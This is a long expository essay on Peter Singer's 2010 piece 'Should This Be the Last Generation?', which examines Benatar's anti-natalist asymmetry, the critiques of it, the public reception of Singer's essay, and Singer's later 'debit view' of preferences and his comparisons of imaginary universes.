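# Peter Singer's "Should This Be the Last Generation?" and the Ethics of Voluntary Human Extinction

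## The arguments about creating people before 2010

The Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer published the essay "Should This Be the Last Generation?" on The New York Times website in June 2010. In it he imagines that everyone alive agrees to be sterilized, so that humanity dies out without coercion, and he concludes that this choice would be wrong. He was responding to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, and above all to the South African philosopher David Benatar, who had defended that view in a book four years earlier.

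The dispute is much older than either of them. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, treat two and a half thousand years of Western philosophy as a reaction to anti-natalist feeling. A reader of Singer can start much later, with the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, whose *The World as Will and Representation* came out at the end of 1818. Schopenhauer thought that wanting drives everything a living thing does. In his view, a creature wants what it lacks, and lacking it hurts. If the creature gets what it wants, the hurt stops for a while, and people call that relief happiness. But success ends only that one want, and the cycle continues as another want or boredom takes over.

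On this view, pleasure is only the removal of a pain, so it is hard to see how a life could be good on balance. The view seems too simple as psychology, because people can enjoy an unexpected joke without first craving it. But anyone who accepts it can quickly conclude that people do not benefit from being created.

### Happy children and miserable children

Utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, had to decide whose welfare to count. Singer sets out two answers in his discussion of killing animals, available in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011). On the total view, we should maximize total welfare, even if the best way to do so is to create new beings who will have good lives. On the prior existence view, we should count only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. Ingmar Persson recounts in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*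 that Singer once suggested in *Practical Ethics* that the total view might apply to animals that feel but have no self-awareness and the prior existence view to self-conscious beings, but dropped the idea in the second edition.

The total view appears to imply that couples have a duty to produce children who would be happy. Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, thought it obvious that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of utilitarianism, had meant no such thing. He argued that calculations of happiness presuppose people whose happiness is in question. The fact that a new child would be happy is therefore not by itself a reason to have it, although the fact that it would be miserable is a reason not to. Decades later Narveson summarized his point in a slogan, that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, not to making happy people.

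Jeff McMahan, in "Problems of Population Theory" (1981), named this pair of judgments "the Asymmetry", now usually called the procreation asymmetry. It holds that a future child's likely misery is a reason not to create it, while its likely happiness is at most a weak reason to create it. McMahan thought that common sense agreed with Narveson, and he was surely right, since hardly anyone believes that a contented childless couple is failing the children they could have had.

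A single principle that supports both judgments is hard to find. On the total view, creating the miserable child is wrong, but the happy child's welfare counts in the same way, so there is a reason to create that child. The prior existence view removes the reason to create the happy child, but it also removes the objection to creating the miserable one, since that child too will exist only if its parents decide to have it.

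Narveson argued that if we create a miserable child, somebody exists who can justly complain, but if we fail to create a happy child, nobody does. Timothy Sprigge replied that the happy child, once created, has just as genuine a reason to be grateful, and it is unclear why complaints should count and gratitude should not. A later proposal from Rivka Weinberg faces the same problem. She holds that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist, because only they have interests. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, his 2012 reply to a group of critics, Benatar tests this on two possible children, Sad and Happy. If we break a duty not to create Sad, a person exists whose interests suffer, but if we break a duty to create Happy, no such person exists. This seems to produce the asymmetry. But if we keep both duties, not creating Sad leaves nobody better off, while creating Happy produces someone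 whose interests we advance. Looking only at the fulfillments therefore gives the reverse asymmetry, and Weinberg needs a reason for looking at the breaches instead.

Jonathan Glover showed in 1977 that these puzzles concern humanity as a whole and not only individual couples, using a thought experiment that *On the survival of humanity* (Johann Frick, 2017) takes up again. Glover imagines a drug that makes everyone who takes it infertile and blissfully content. If the whole world takes it, the present generation is the last, and nobody minds. Most of the ordinary objections to extinction do not apply, because no one dies early, grieves for missing grandchildren or acts under duress. On the prior existence view, it is difficult to find anything wrong with the drug, since everyone whose welfare counts benefits from it. On the total view, whether taking the drug is wrong depends on how the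 lives of later generations would have gone. If most of them would have been good, the bliss of one generation does not make up for losing them all. The procreation asymmetry seems at first to support taking the drug, because it implies that we have a reason to prevent the miserable lives that would otherwise follow but little or no reason to create the happy ones. Some philosophers have since argued that this misreads the asymmetry.

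The American environmentalist Les Knight founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991. Its supporters ask everyone to stop having children so that the species dies out and the rest of nature can recover. The philosopher Stephen Hicks, who is clearly hostile to the movement, also attributes its motives to environmentalism. The movement's argument would no longer apply if humans learned to live without damaging anything else, but Benatar's still would, because it is about the harm that life does to the person living it.

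### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) defends conclusions he calls grim-sounding: coming into existence is always a serious harm, procreation is always wrong, it is wrong not to abort a fetus in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and it would be better if humanity became extinct because no new people were created. He gives two arguments, and intends each to work without the other. Philosophers have mostly debated the one that compares a world in which a person, X, exists with a world in which X never exists.

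| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

Benatar compares existing with never existing in each row of the table. In the pain row, never existing has an advantage, because the presence of pain is bad and its absence is good. In the pleasure row, he argues, existing has no advantage over never existing. X's pleasures are good for X, but they would be an advantage only if their absence were bad, and it isn't bad when there is no X to go without them. Never existing is therefore better than existing in one respect and worse in none, so he concludes that existing is worse for X and that bringing X into existence harms X.

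This reasoning does not depend on how much pain or pleasure X has. If X had ninety delightful years and one pricked finger, we would ordinarily weigh the pleasure against the pain and judge the life splendid. In Benatar's table, however, the pain counts against existence, while the pleasure does not count for it. Brill (2012), in *Sick and Healthy*, calls it remarkable that a single pin-prick should seem to be enough to make existence a harm. Benatar does exempt a life with no pain. As Campbell Brown notes, he regards such a life as neither a harm nor a benefit, and thinks we should be indifferent between it and never existing.

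An early reviewer, Christopher Belshaw, called Benatar's argument "dreadful" for ignoring quantities. In *Better if it had never been*, Benatar replied that quantities matter when somebody would miss the pleasures, and that Belshaw had applied intuitions from those cases to one where nobody would miss them.

Benatar's claim about pleasure is the strange one, and in the book he supports it with an analogy. Sick often falls ill but has a capacity for quick recovery. Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but it gives Sick no advantage over Healthy, who has no use for it. The analogy works for remedies, but pleasure may not be one. If Schopenhauer was right that satisfaction only ever relieves a want, then someone who never has wants loses nothing by missing it. If some pleasures are good in their own right, the comparison with a capacity for quick recovery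 does not obviously carry over.

Benatar does not rest everything on the analogy, or on the bare appeal of the four entries. He offers his asymmetry as the best explanation of four judgments that most people already make:

- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, and no duty to create people who would lead happy ones. (This is the procreation asymmetry, put in terms of duties.)
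- It is odd to give the benefit to the child as one's reason for having a child. It is not odd to give the child's suffering as one's reason for not having it.
- Parents can regret, for the sake of a suffering child, that they created that child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never came to exist, the failure to create one.
- We are rightly sad about people suffering in distant places. We shed no tears for the happy people who are missing from uninhabited islands and planets.

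All of these make sense if the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad. It is then good that the empty planet has no pain, and there is no reason to be sad that it has no pleasure.

Critics looked for other explanations. Thaddeus Metz suggested that it is permissible to start a life if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar answered that this principle restates the judgment about duties without explaining it, and that Metz had no explanation for the case of the empty planets. David Spurrett doubted that the judgment about duties is so widely shared, since many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to reproduce. Benatar pointed out that those people would be having children for the sake of God or the nation, while the judgment concerns what we owe to the children.

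### Harman's and Bradley's objections

Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, asks for whom the absence of pain is supposed to be good. It may be good impersonally, meaning that the world is better for having less suffering in it. That is plausible, but it cannot show that creating X harms X. For that, the absence of pain has to be good for X, who in this scenario never exists. Benatar told her that throughout his argument he does mean that the absence is good judged by the interests of the person who would have existed. Harman then raises what she regards as her central objection. If the absence of something that would have been bad for X is good for X, the same reasoning seems to imply that the absence of something that would have been good for X is bad for X, which contradicts Benatar's claim that absent pleasure is "not bad".

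Benatar addresses this in "Still Better Never to Have Been" (2013). He allows that one could call the absent pleasures bad without contradicting oneself, because his asymmetry is a claim about value, not logic. But he thinks we should not call them bad, because we would then have to give up the four judgments. We would have a strong reason to produce as many happy children as we could, and empty planets would be a tragedy.

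So Benatar's defense fails if there is a less controversial way to keep those judgments, and Harman thinks there is. On her view, we have strong reasons to avoid causing suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. This explains the difference in duties without claiming that the absence of suffering is good for someone who never lives. It explains our judgment about the distant planets less well, because nobody is in a position to cause anything there, but Weinberg's point that we have no one to be sad for is enough to explain that case. Benatar can rightly say that his single explanation is simpler than these two. But accepting it means accepting that the ninety-year life with the pricked finger is a harm, and most philosophers would rather keep the two explanations.

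Ben Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, believes that Benatar's argument goes wrong earlier, in its use of the words "good" and "better". On one standard definition, a state of affairs is good if and only if it is better than its own absence. If X's pleasure is good, then it is better than no pleasure, and existence has an advantage after all. On a rival definition, a state is good if it is better than some indifferent state. It follows that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Benatar says that X's pleasure is good and that its absence is not good, so he has to accept that the pleasure is better, which he denies.

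Bradley considers two defenses of Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain, and rejects both. The first is that the absence of pleasure where there is no person has no value at all, not even zero, and so cannot be compared with pleasure. Bradley replies that the absence of pain where there is no person would then have no value either, and could not be compared with pain. The second is that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal. Here too Bradley sees no reason, other than saving the theory, why pain should be comparable with its absence when pleasure is not. He concludes that existing is better than not existing in one way and worse in another, so a life with more good than bad in it is worth starting.

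Benatar answers charges of this sort by saying that the entries in his table record relative value. In his reply to Metz, he explains that absent pain is "good" in the sense of being better than the pain X would have had, and that absent pleasure is "not bad" in the sense of being no worse than the pleasure X would have had. This may well save him from contradiction, since he can say that pleasure is better than its absence only for someone who exists to miss it. But if "not bad" simply means "no worse than X's pleasures", the table already includes the claim that those pleasures give existence no advantage, and comparing its rows adds no support for that claim. The steps are valid, but the conclusion depends on the four judgments and on whether Benatar's account of them is the best one.

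### The quality of life, extinction and suicide

Rejecting the asymmetry does not answer Benatar's other argument, which allows that the good things in a life can in principle make up for the bad but denies that they do in real lives. People say otherwise, and Harman sets out Benatar's reasons for distrusting them. People tend to see whatever happens as for the best, a habit that psychologists call Pollyannaism. They also get used to misfortune, so that some time after their lives have got worse they report being about as satisfied as before. And they judge their lives by comparison with other human lives, so they overlook defects that all human lives share. Benatar also points to discomforts that people ignore, such as the part of each day that we spend hungry, thirsty or tired, and to widely recognized harms such as painful illness and early death. Even if a few lives are worth having,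 he thinks that prospective parents cannot know in advance that they are creating one of them, and that they have no right to take the risk.

Harman thinks the worry is fair but the conclusion is unproven. She is not convinced that ordinary hunger or tiredness is a bad experience. More importantly, love and rewarding work may be worth so much that everyday discomforts hardly matter in comparison, and perhaps even a cancer at a young age does not cancel out their value. If people are biased about their lives, their reports are unreliable, but it does not follow that an unbiased report would be negative. To show that, Benatar needs to give doubters some reason to accept his way of weighing a marriage against a lifetime of minor aches.

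Either argument implies that humanity should die out. If every new life harms the person who lives it, people should have no children, and the empty world that resulted would be an improvement. Benatar does not want the law to bring this about. According to Harman, Benatar compares procreation to abortion and argues that even if procreation does grave harm, a ban may be illegitimate because reasonable people disagree about whether procreation does such harm.

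Benatar also denies that his view recommends suicide, because he distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Most people apply a different standard to each. They would think it better not to create a child who will lack a limb, but would be appalled at the suggestion that a person who lacks one should die. In Benatar's view, the standards differ because someone who already exists can have an interest in continuing to exist. This fits with his asymmetry, which says that the absence of pleasure is not bad only when nobody is deprived of it. A person who dies tomorrow is deprived of whatever good the later years would have held, and that loss counts in full.

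Harman agrees that the asymmetry does not commit Benatar to endorsing suicide, but she thinks that his quality-of-life argument does. He says that human lives are very bad, not just slightly too bad to be worth starting, and he nowhere suggests that the good parts come late, so the same reasoning should apply to the years a person has left. In *Better No Longer to Be*, McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett go further and argue that his two arguments together make suicide preferable to continuing to live. An interest in continuing to live can block this conclusion only if it outweighs everything that Benatar says is wrong with the years to come, so the worse he says those years are, the stronger the interest must be. Belshaw, who found the argument dreadful when he reviewed it, has since reached the bleaker position himself. In *A Response to McMahan* (2024), he argues that the bad parts of a life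 give reasons against starting it and the good parts give none in favor, and he advises against starting a life and recommends ending one that has started.

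## The essay of June 2010 and how it was received

Singer published his essay on June 6, 2010, in The Stone, a philosophy blog that The New York Times had just started. According to Philosophy News' *Make the World a Better Place*, contributors to The Stone wrote to start discussions, and Singer spends almost no time answering the questions he asks. He gives his own opinion in a few sentences near the end, which strongly affected how people read him.

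### From one child to the whole species

Singer begins with how people decide whether to have a child. He says they usually ask whether it would be good for themselves, their partner, their other children or their own parents. Some also worry about adding to a population of nearly seven billion. Very few ask whether existing would be good for the child, and those who do generally have a special reason, such as a devastating illness in the family.

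The blog post *Keeping up with The Times* (2010) disputes Singer's claim that "very few" people ask whether coming into existence would be good for the child. Its author, who writes as a mother and draws on anthropology, points out that prenatal testing has become routine in the United States and that doctors press women over 35 to have it. She cites *Testing Women, Testing the Fetus*, Rayna Rapp's study of how women make that decision, and says that many of them are troubled about the child's own good and about what a disabled child would mean for its brothers and sisters. She is probably right that Singer underestimated how often people ask. But the women in her example ask because they fear an illness, an exception Singer had already allowed. He wanted to know why hardly anyone asks about a child who is likely to be healthy.

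Singer's answer starts from the procreation asymmetry, noting that we don't usually treat a child's good prospects as a reason to have the child. He then asks how good a life has to be before it is reasonable to start it, and whether the lives of most people in rich countries are good enough.

To show that the answer might be no, Singer turns to Schopenhauer and then to Benatar, whose *Better Never to Have Been* he calls a fine book. He takes two arguments from it, changing the argument from asymmetry a little. In Singer's version, creating someone who will suffer harms that person, but creating someone who will have a good life does not benefit them. Few of us would inflict severe suffering on an innocent child, even if that were the only way to bring many other children into the world. Yet if people keep reproducing, some children are certain to suffer severely. Reproduction therefore harms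 some children severely and benefits none. Benatar's own asymmetry makes every birth a harm, though only a very small one for someone who lives ninety delightful years and suffers only a pricked finger. Singer's version focuses on the children who suffer most, so a reader can take it seriously without believing that the other births do any harm.

The other is Benatar's argument about the quality of life. In summarizing it, Singer focuses on unfulfilled desires and adds that our illusion of living well may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive.

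### The last-generation scenario

Singer then introduces a thought experiment about climate change. Thoughtful people give up meat or flying to reduce their emissions, but the people climate change will hurt most have not yet been conceived. If there were no future generations, we would have much less to feel guilty about. Singer therefore asks why we don't all agree to be sterilized. Nobody would have to make sacrifices, and we could "party our way into extinction". He grants that universal agreement is impossible but asks us to imagine it.

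Singer mentions two defenses of this scenario. Benatar's is that sterilization is good because it spares future children the harm of existing. The other, which we can call the no-losers defense, is open to people who are much more cheerful about life. It holds that sterilization makes us better off, because we lose our guilt about what we are doing to future generations, and makes nobody worse off, because nobody else will exist. This defense would work equally well if every future life were going to be wonderful.

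The two defenses are hard to reconcile. If people who never exist cannot be worse off for missing a good life, it is hard to see how they could be better off for missing a bad one, and Benatar needs to claim something close to that. The no-losers defense also assumes that we would gain. But people can relieve their guilt by polluting less, and someone who badly wanted children, or who expected younger people to look after them in old age, might find that they lost more than they gained from a clear conscience.

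Singer then asks whether a world with people in it is better than one without, setting aside what humans do to other species. He assumes that the only alternative to the present kind of world is one that contains nothing sentient (nothing that can feel). He also assumes that everyone would agree to choose the world without sentient beings, so the choice would violate no existing person's rights. He asks whether people who do not exist can have a right to come into existence, but leaves the question open.

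These assumptions remove the usual complaints about coercion, but if all humans were sterilized, the other animals would remain. *Reductio Ad Absurdum Strikes Again*, in First Things, objected that death and suffering would still rule a world without us. The fate of animals is especially important in Singer's case, since he became famous with *Animal Liberation*. If the misery humans cause animals outweighs human happiness, a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare could favor human extinction even though most human lives are good. Singer's verdict on the empty universe does not settle whether human extinction would be better once animals are counted.

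Singer thinks it would be wrong to choose the non-sentient universe because, in his judgment, life is worth living for most people. Even if that is not yet true, he is optimistic that within a century or two humans will learn from their mistakes and bring about a world with far less suffering. He then asks readers whether life is worth living, whether a future child's interests are a reason to create it, and whether we can justify continuing the species when we know that doing so will cause some innocent people to suffer.

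### What the verdict depends on

Suppose, using invented numbers, that exactly 100 more people will live if humanity continues. Ninety-five will have lives worth +10 and five will have lives worth −10, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If everyone now alive agrees to be sterilized, none of the 100 will exist.

| Way of counting | 95 good lives | 5 bad lives | Result for continuing |
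|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +950 | −50 | +900 |
| Procreation asymmetry, with simple addition | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Prior existence view | Not counted | Not counted | Nothing either way, so present people's interests decide |

Singer thinks humanity should continue because most people's lives are worth living. On the prior existence view, this reason does not count in favor of creating future people, because those 100 people will exist only if we decide to have them. We would have to ask how sterilization affects people alive today. It would be wrong if they would be miserable without children. But if they would be better off, as the no-losers defense assumes, the prior existence view gives no ground for calling the choice wrong, however good the 95 lives would have been. To reach his verdict, Singer has to go beyond that view and give some weight to the good lives of people who need never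 exist.

The total view could justify continuing the human species, but not just because most lives are good. If 95 good lives were worth +1 each and five bad ones −20 each, the total would be −5, and extinction would be better on the total view. The result depends on how good the good lives are and how bad the bad ones are, and Singer doesn't estimate either.

A weak form of the procreation asymmetry would also suffice, in which a future person's happiness counts for something but less than the same amount of misery. In the original example, the good lives outweigh the bad ones if we give happiness more than one nineteenth of the weight of misery, because 950 divided by 19 is 50. Only someone who gives happiness almost no weight gets a negative answer. The −50 in the table also depends on simply adding lives up. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*,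 Mogensen draws on his earlier argument that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism.

Singer's optimism raises a harder problem. Suppose that of the next 100 people, 40 have lives worth +10 and 60 have lives worth −10, for a total of −200. The 100 people after them do as well as in the original example, for a total of +900. On the total view, humanity should continue because the later gain outweighs the earlier loss. But the 60 people with bad lives do not benefit from that gain. Singer had just reported Benatar's premise that few of us would inflict severe suffering on an innocent child in order to bring many other children into the world. His fallback position seems to require this, and he does not explain why the premise is wrong or does not apply.

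Singer also relies on his judgment that most lives are worth living, shortly after describing Benatar's argument that such judgments are an illusion. He may be right, and Benatar's argument has the weaknesses Harman found in it. But in the essay Singer asserts his conclusion without arguing for it. This is a reasonable way to start a discussion, though it left his critics free to treat the conclusion as an afterthought.

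### Readers and critics

The essay drew 1,155 comments, according to Janie Cheaney's column *To breed or not to breed?* in the Christian magazine WORLD. Cheaney sampled about a tenth of them and found that slightly over half more or less agreed with Benatar that the world would be better off without people.

This is weak evidence about what readers thought. Cheaney does not explain how she chose the comments or what she counted as agreeing "more or less". Even a random sample of about 115 would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, so the true share could easily have been under half. People who comment on an essay about extinction are also not typical readers, let alone typical people. And an environmentalist can think the world would be better off without people, for the sake of the forests and the whales, without accepting any of Benatar's claims about the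 harm of being born. The sample does show that dozens of people were willing to defend the idea in public, which a reader who knew only the published criticism would not have guessed.

Much of that criticism came from religious and conservative writers. The clearest misreading was in the National Catholic Register, which quoted the sterilization passage as Singer's "solution" to climate change and called him an evil man without mentioning that he rejects the idea. Most other critics reported his verdict but gave it little weight. Cheaney called it a form of bait-and-switch. The bioethicist Wesley Smith, in *Peter Singer* (First Things), described Singer as sympathizing with extinction and called the whole discussion "nihilism on stilts", before acknowledging that Singer "takes a step back". Hicks, whose objections are secular, thought the conclusion was a tacked-on compromise. At LifeSiteNews,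 Peter J. Smith (2010), in *Princeton Philosopher*, accurately reported that Singer distances himself from Benatar, but the headline suggests the opposite.

Some of Singer's critics had not read Benatar either. Wesley Smith admits this in his first sentence. Benatar, who keeps a list of responses to his book, had already complained about the "stunning arrogance" of people who review it without reading it. Cheaney tells her readers that Benatar sees no positive side to life, but Benatar holds that pleasure is good for anyone who exists to enjoy it.

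Supporters of extinction could misread the essay too. Les Knight of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wrote in to answer Hicks and referred to "anti-natalists like Benatar and Singer". Hicks had accused Singer of asking people to sacrifice their lives for other beings, but Singer's scenario is attractive precisely because it requires no sacrifices. Knight made the fair point that a person who has no children need not give up their life or happiness.

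In *Peter Singer muses on the meaning of life*, a short piece for the bioethics newsletter BioEdge, Cook responded to Christian blogs that had attacked Singer as blind to the value of human life. He wrote that Singer was only publicizing a fellow utilitarian's provocative idea and was himself more cheerful, but Cook still thought that "miserabilism" was inherent in utilitarianism. The radio commentator Chuck Colson took a similar view in Crosswalk's *Partying Toward Extinction* (2010). He conceded that Singer was not really advocating extinction, but argued that utilitarians want less pain and that the most effective way to reduce it is to eliminate everyone who can feel it.

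Colson's point would work against a utilitarian who cared only about suffering. On the total view, happiness counts as well, and ending humanity in the example above prevents 50 units of misery but also 950 units of happiness. Cook calls Benatar a utilitarian, but this is doubtful, because no ordinary utilitarian would conclude that a pricked finger makes ninety delightful years a harm. Colson made a stronger point when he recalled that people who thought sterilization necessary for the sake of future generations had never waited for consent. Singer avoids this objection in his thought experiment by stipulating that everyone agrees, but that stipulation would not stop a government that took up the idea from sterilizing people without their consent.

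Collin Hansen, in Christianity Today's *Peter Singer's Swan Song* (2010), read the essay more carefully and found a weakness in it. Singer hopes that humans will learn from their past mistakes, but Hansen answers that history gives little support for this. Hansen himself expects sin and suffering to last until Christ returns, but he thinks Christians should have children anyway, since God commanded it and promises redemption. A reader who does not share his faith can still accept his doubt about progress. If the next two centuries are no better than the last two, Singer's case against extinction depends entirely on his claim that most lives are already worth living.

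Other readers saw no point in the question. Bownds (2010), in *Is life worth living?*, compared humans who ask about the meaning of life to a dog trying to understand quantum physics, and declined to worry about anything that would not interest his two cats. A commenter on his blog replied that Benatar's argument is about suffering and how to prevent it, a more ordinary subject. Wesley Smith was indignant that anyone should have to "justify" continuing the species. But parents do sometimes have to justify having a child, for example when they know the child will inherit a painful disease, and it is not obvious why the question becomes improper when we ask it about everyone at once.

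### Should a believer in the argument commit suicide?

A writer for The New Atlantis offered a quicker rebuttal, arguing that anyone who believes we should not exist, and who is fully consistent, should kill himself immediately, before telling anyone. The writer concluded that philosophers who defend the view must be living on the assumption that their lives are worth living, since they are still alive.

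This objection fails against Singer, because he says that most lives are worth living. It also fails against the no-losers defense, which supports extinction on the ground that people already alive would enjoy themselves more. It has some force against Benatar. His distinction between starting a life and continuing one protects his asymmetry from the objection, but perhaps not his claim that human lives are very bad.

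Even then, the objection would not refute Benatar's claim that coming into existence is a harm. If his principles require him to kill himself and he does not, then he is inconsistent or afraid, or he has stayed alive for his family's sake. The New Atlantis writer also remarks that no utilitarian philosopher he knows of has had the confidence to tell suicidal people to go ahead. A simpler explanation than a lack of confidence is that these philosophers do not think their view implies that they should.

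The same writer accuses Singer of assuming that life in poor countries is not worth living, because Singer asks whether life is worth living "for most people in developed nations today". The accusation is unfair, since Singer was asking whether even comfortable lives are good enough to be worth starting, and his verdict is about most people, not only the rich.

The comments around the article get closer to the real disagreement. The writer quotes Pierce Moffett, a reader of Singer's essay, who describes the joy of his five-year-old daughter climbing into his lap each morning and says that having her has made it possible for her to know that joy with a child of her own. A commenter at The New Atlantis answers that the daughter didn't need this joy before she existed, and that somebody making Moffett's case would have to show why it is good to create a person with needs in order to satisfy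 them. Moffett clearly feels that it is good, and so do most parents. Singer's verdict commits him to agreeing with Moffett that happiness gives us some reason to create the people who will have it, but his essay does not answer the commenter's objection.

### After the first essay

Singer returned to the subject on June 16 with "'Last Generation?': A Response", which Benatar lists beside the original. Bownds, writing on June 21, and Colson, on June 24, discuss the first essay but do not mention the second. *Modern ethics in 77 arguments*, a collection of pieces from The Stone, includes the first essay in its section on the future.

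Benatar (2020) later challenged Singer on different ground, starting from Singer's long-held view that affluent people have extensive duties to the world's poor. In *Famine, Affluence, and Procreation*, Benatar infers that the rich should stop having children and give the poor the money they would have spent on raising children. He adds that the poor, and possibly the rich, should stop because this would prevent the very bad things that would otherwise happen to their children. The duty to redirect money would not by itself lead to extinction, since it would end once nobody was poor. The duty to prevent bad things could lead to extinction, but only if we count the suffering the children would avoid and ignore the happiness they would miss. Singer can reject that way of counting if he accepts the total view.

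## Singer's fuller reasons, from 2011 onward

Singer gives the argument missing from the essay in the third edition of his applied ethics textbook, *Practical Ethics* (2011), whose preface he signed in the same year as the essay. He admits that the sections that left him most uncertain are those on whether creating a new being can make up for killing a similar one. The previous edition had relied only on preference utilitarianism, which judges actions by how far they satisfy preferences, and he no longer felt confident that it could answer such questions. Singer also thanks Benatar, who had spent a year at his research center in Princeton, for their discussions there.

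### Two women and two climate policies

To show that the prior existence view is inadequate, Singer borrows a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman who is three months pregnant learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. Another woman is about to stop using contraception. Her doctor tells her that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, which in this case can't be cured, but that a child she conceives later won't have it. The pregnant woman doesn't take the pill, the other woman doesn't wait, and each has a disabled child.

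Singer thinks that both women acted wrongly, and equally so if waiting was no harder than taking a pill. The pregnant woman's child can complain that her life would have been better if her mother had taken the pill. The other woman's child cannot say the same of waiting, because a different egg and sperm would then have produced a different child, and she would never have lived. So her mother did not harm her. Singer suggests that the mother was wrong not to have the healthier child. That explanation requires giving weight to someone who will exist only if the mother decides to create them, which the prior existence view does not allow.

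Singer adapts another of Parfit's cases to climate change. Under Business as Usual, we keep using the cheapest energy, and we and our children live well. Sometime in the next century life gets much worse and stays that way for several centuries, though it remains worth living. Under Sustainability, we give up fossil fuels quickly and live slightly less well, and distant generations do far better. Our choice affects where people travel and work, and therefore who meets whom and which children they have. If we choose Business as Usual, we could leave the people of the twenty-third century a document explaining that under Sustainability they would never have existed. On the prior existence view this is a good defense of our choice, and Singer takes that as a reason to reject the view.

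Neither case shows that we have a reason to create happy people. As McMahan points out in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), Parfit's comparison involves the same number of people whatever anyone does, because each woman has one child. The choice about extinction is between some people and none, so a person could agree that the woman should have waited and still see nothing wrong with universal sterilization. To show how much this difference can matter, McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old who then lives to 80 with creating someone who lives to 60. Both provide sixty years of good life, but he finds it hard to believe that the reason to create is as strong as the reason to save, and he notes that Parfit never claimed it was. McMahan does think we have some reason to create people who would live well.

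### The debit view

Singer also had to answer an objection to preference utilitarianism itself. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, reviewing the first edition, had argued that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, then so can new preferences created to replace it. A preference utilitarian would then have no objection in principle to killing a person and producing a contented replacement.

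In the extract from his book that the National Humanities Center put online, Singer answers that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating one in order to satisfy it is a different matter. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. We do sometimes take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but then we already want the pleasure of the meal.

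He therefore compares an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit and adds nothing more. This view neatly explains the procreation asymmetry. Parents who create a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die open debits that nobody can cancel. Parents who create a happy child open debits that the child's later satisfactions will cancel, so the result is neutral. The debit view also explains what was wrong with the two women's choices and with Business as Usual, since in each case people leave larger debits than they needed to.

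Nobody gets everything they want, so under the debit view every life leaves a debt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person forms 1,000 preferences and satisfies 990. The satisfied preferences add up to zero, and the other ten leave a debt of 10. Five billion such people leave a debt of 50 billion, while a world without feeling beings has no debt and ranks first. The view therefore implies that it would have been better if none of us had existed. Benatar reaches the same conclusion, but this argument doesn't use his asymmetry between pain and pleasure. Singer sees the resemblance, and says that one of Benatar's arguments about the quality of life relies on something like the debit view.

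Singer rejected the ledger model in the 1993 edition because of this result, but in 2011 he tried to keep the model while avoiding the result.

### Party & Go and the imaginary universes

In the book, Singer presents the last-generation scenario again as a third climate policy, "Party & Go". People use energy even more wastefully than under Business as Usual, and everyone agrees to sterilization so that no later generation suffers for it. Singer assumes that nobody minds being in the last generation. He also assumes either that animals, which the essay had set aside, are no worse off or that we sterilize them too. Under these assumptions, the debit view seems to provide no objection, because people alive now lead better lives and nobody else exists to have unsatisfied preferences.

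Singer looks for an objection to the debit view by comparing two universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains a being that can feel. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who enjoy love, friendship and meaningful work, bring up children, cherish forests and animals, and write music as good as Mozart's. They prevent or relieve many forms of suffering, but they die, and some of their desires go unsatisfied. The debit view implies that the Nonsentient Universe is better, but Singer thinks it is obviously worse.

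He doesn't think we can defend this judgment by imagining ourselves as the people in the Peopled Universe. His teacher R. M. Hare had argued this way about abortion, saying that those of us who are glad our parents did not abort us should, other things being equal, not abort a fetus that will become someone who enjoys life. Singer replies that people who may never exist have no preferences for us to satisfy, and he compares creating preferences in order to satisfy them to making people thirsty and then offering them water.

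So the Peopled Universe must be better because of some value that does not depend on preferences. This value might be pleasure alone, as the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick believed, or it might include love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. Singer leaves the list open. If any such thing is valuable, there is a case against Party & Go, which prevents lives that could have contained a great deal of it.

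Some people told Singer that the Nonsentient Universe is neither better nor worse than any other, because no scale of value applies to it. He asks them to consider a Hellish Universe, whose only inhabitants are small children who suffer agonizing pain for several years and then die. They agree that it is worse than the Nonsentient Universe, so they can compare an empty universe with an inhabited one. This is a good answer to them, but it doesn't refute Benatar, who accepts such comparisons and thinks the empty universe is always better.

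Singer admits that he has no argument likely to persuade someone who denies that the Peopled Universe is better. A preference utilitarian could say that the two universes are equally good, and that we resist this only because evolution gave us an instinct to reproduce and care for our children. Singer also admits that he now has two kinds of value and no rule for weighing one against the other. In the invented example, each life leaves a debt of 10 but also contains some love, knowledge and pleasure. Singer doesn't say how much love makes up for an unsatisfied preference, so we can't tell whether the life is worth creating.

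Hedonistic utilitarians, who care only about the balance of pleasure over pain, avoid this problem. But they have to consider the Happy Sheep Universe, where sheep have plenty of grass, lambs play in the fields, and adults die quickly and painlessly once their young have grown up. If the sheep have a larger surplus of pleasure than the people, hedonists must prefer the sheep. Singer agrees that the sheep are better than nothing, but if knowledge and friendship are valuable in themselves, he has a reason to rank the people higher.

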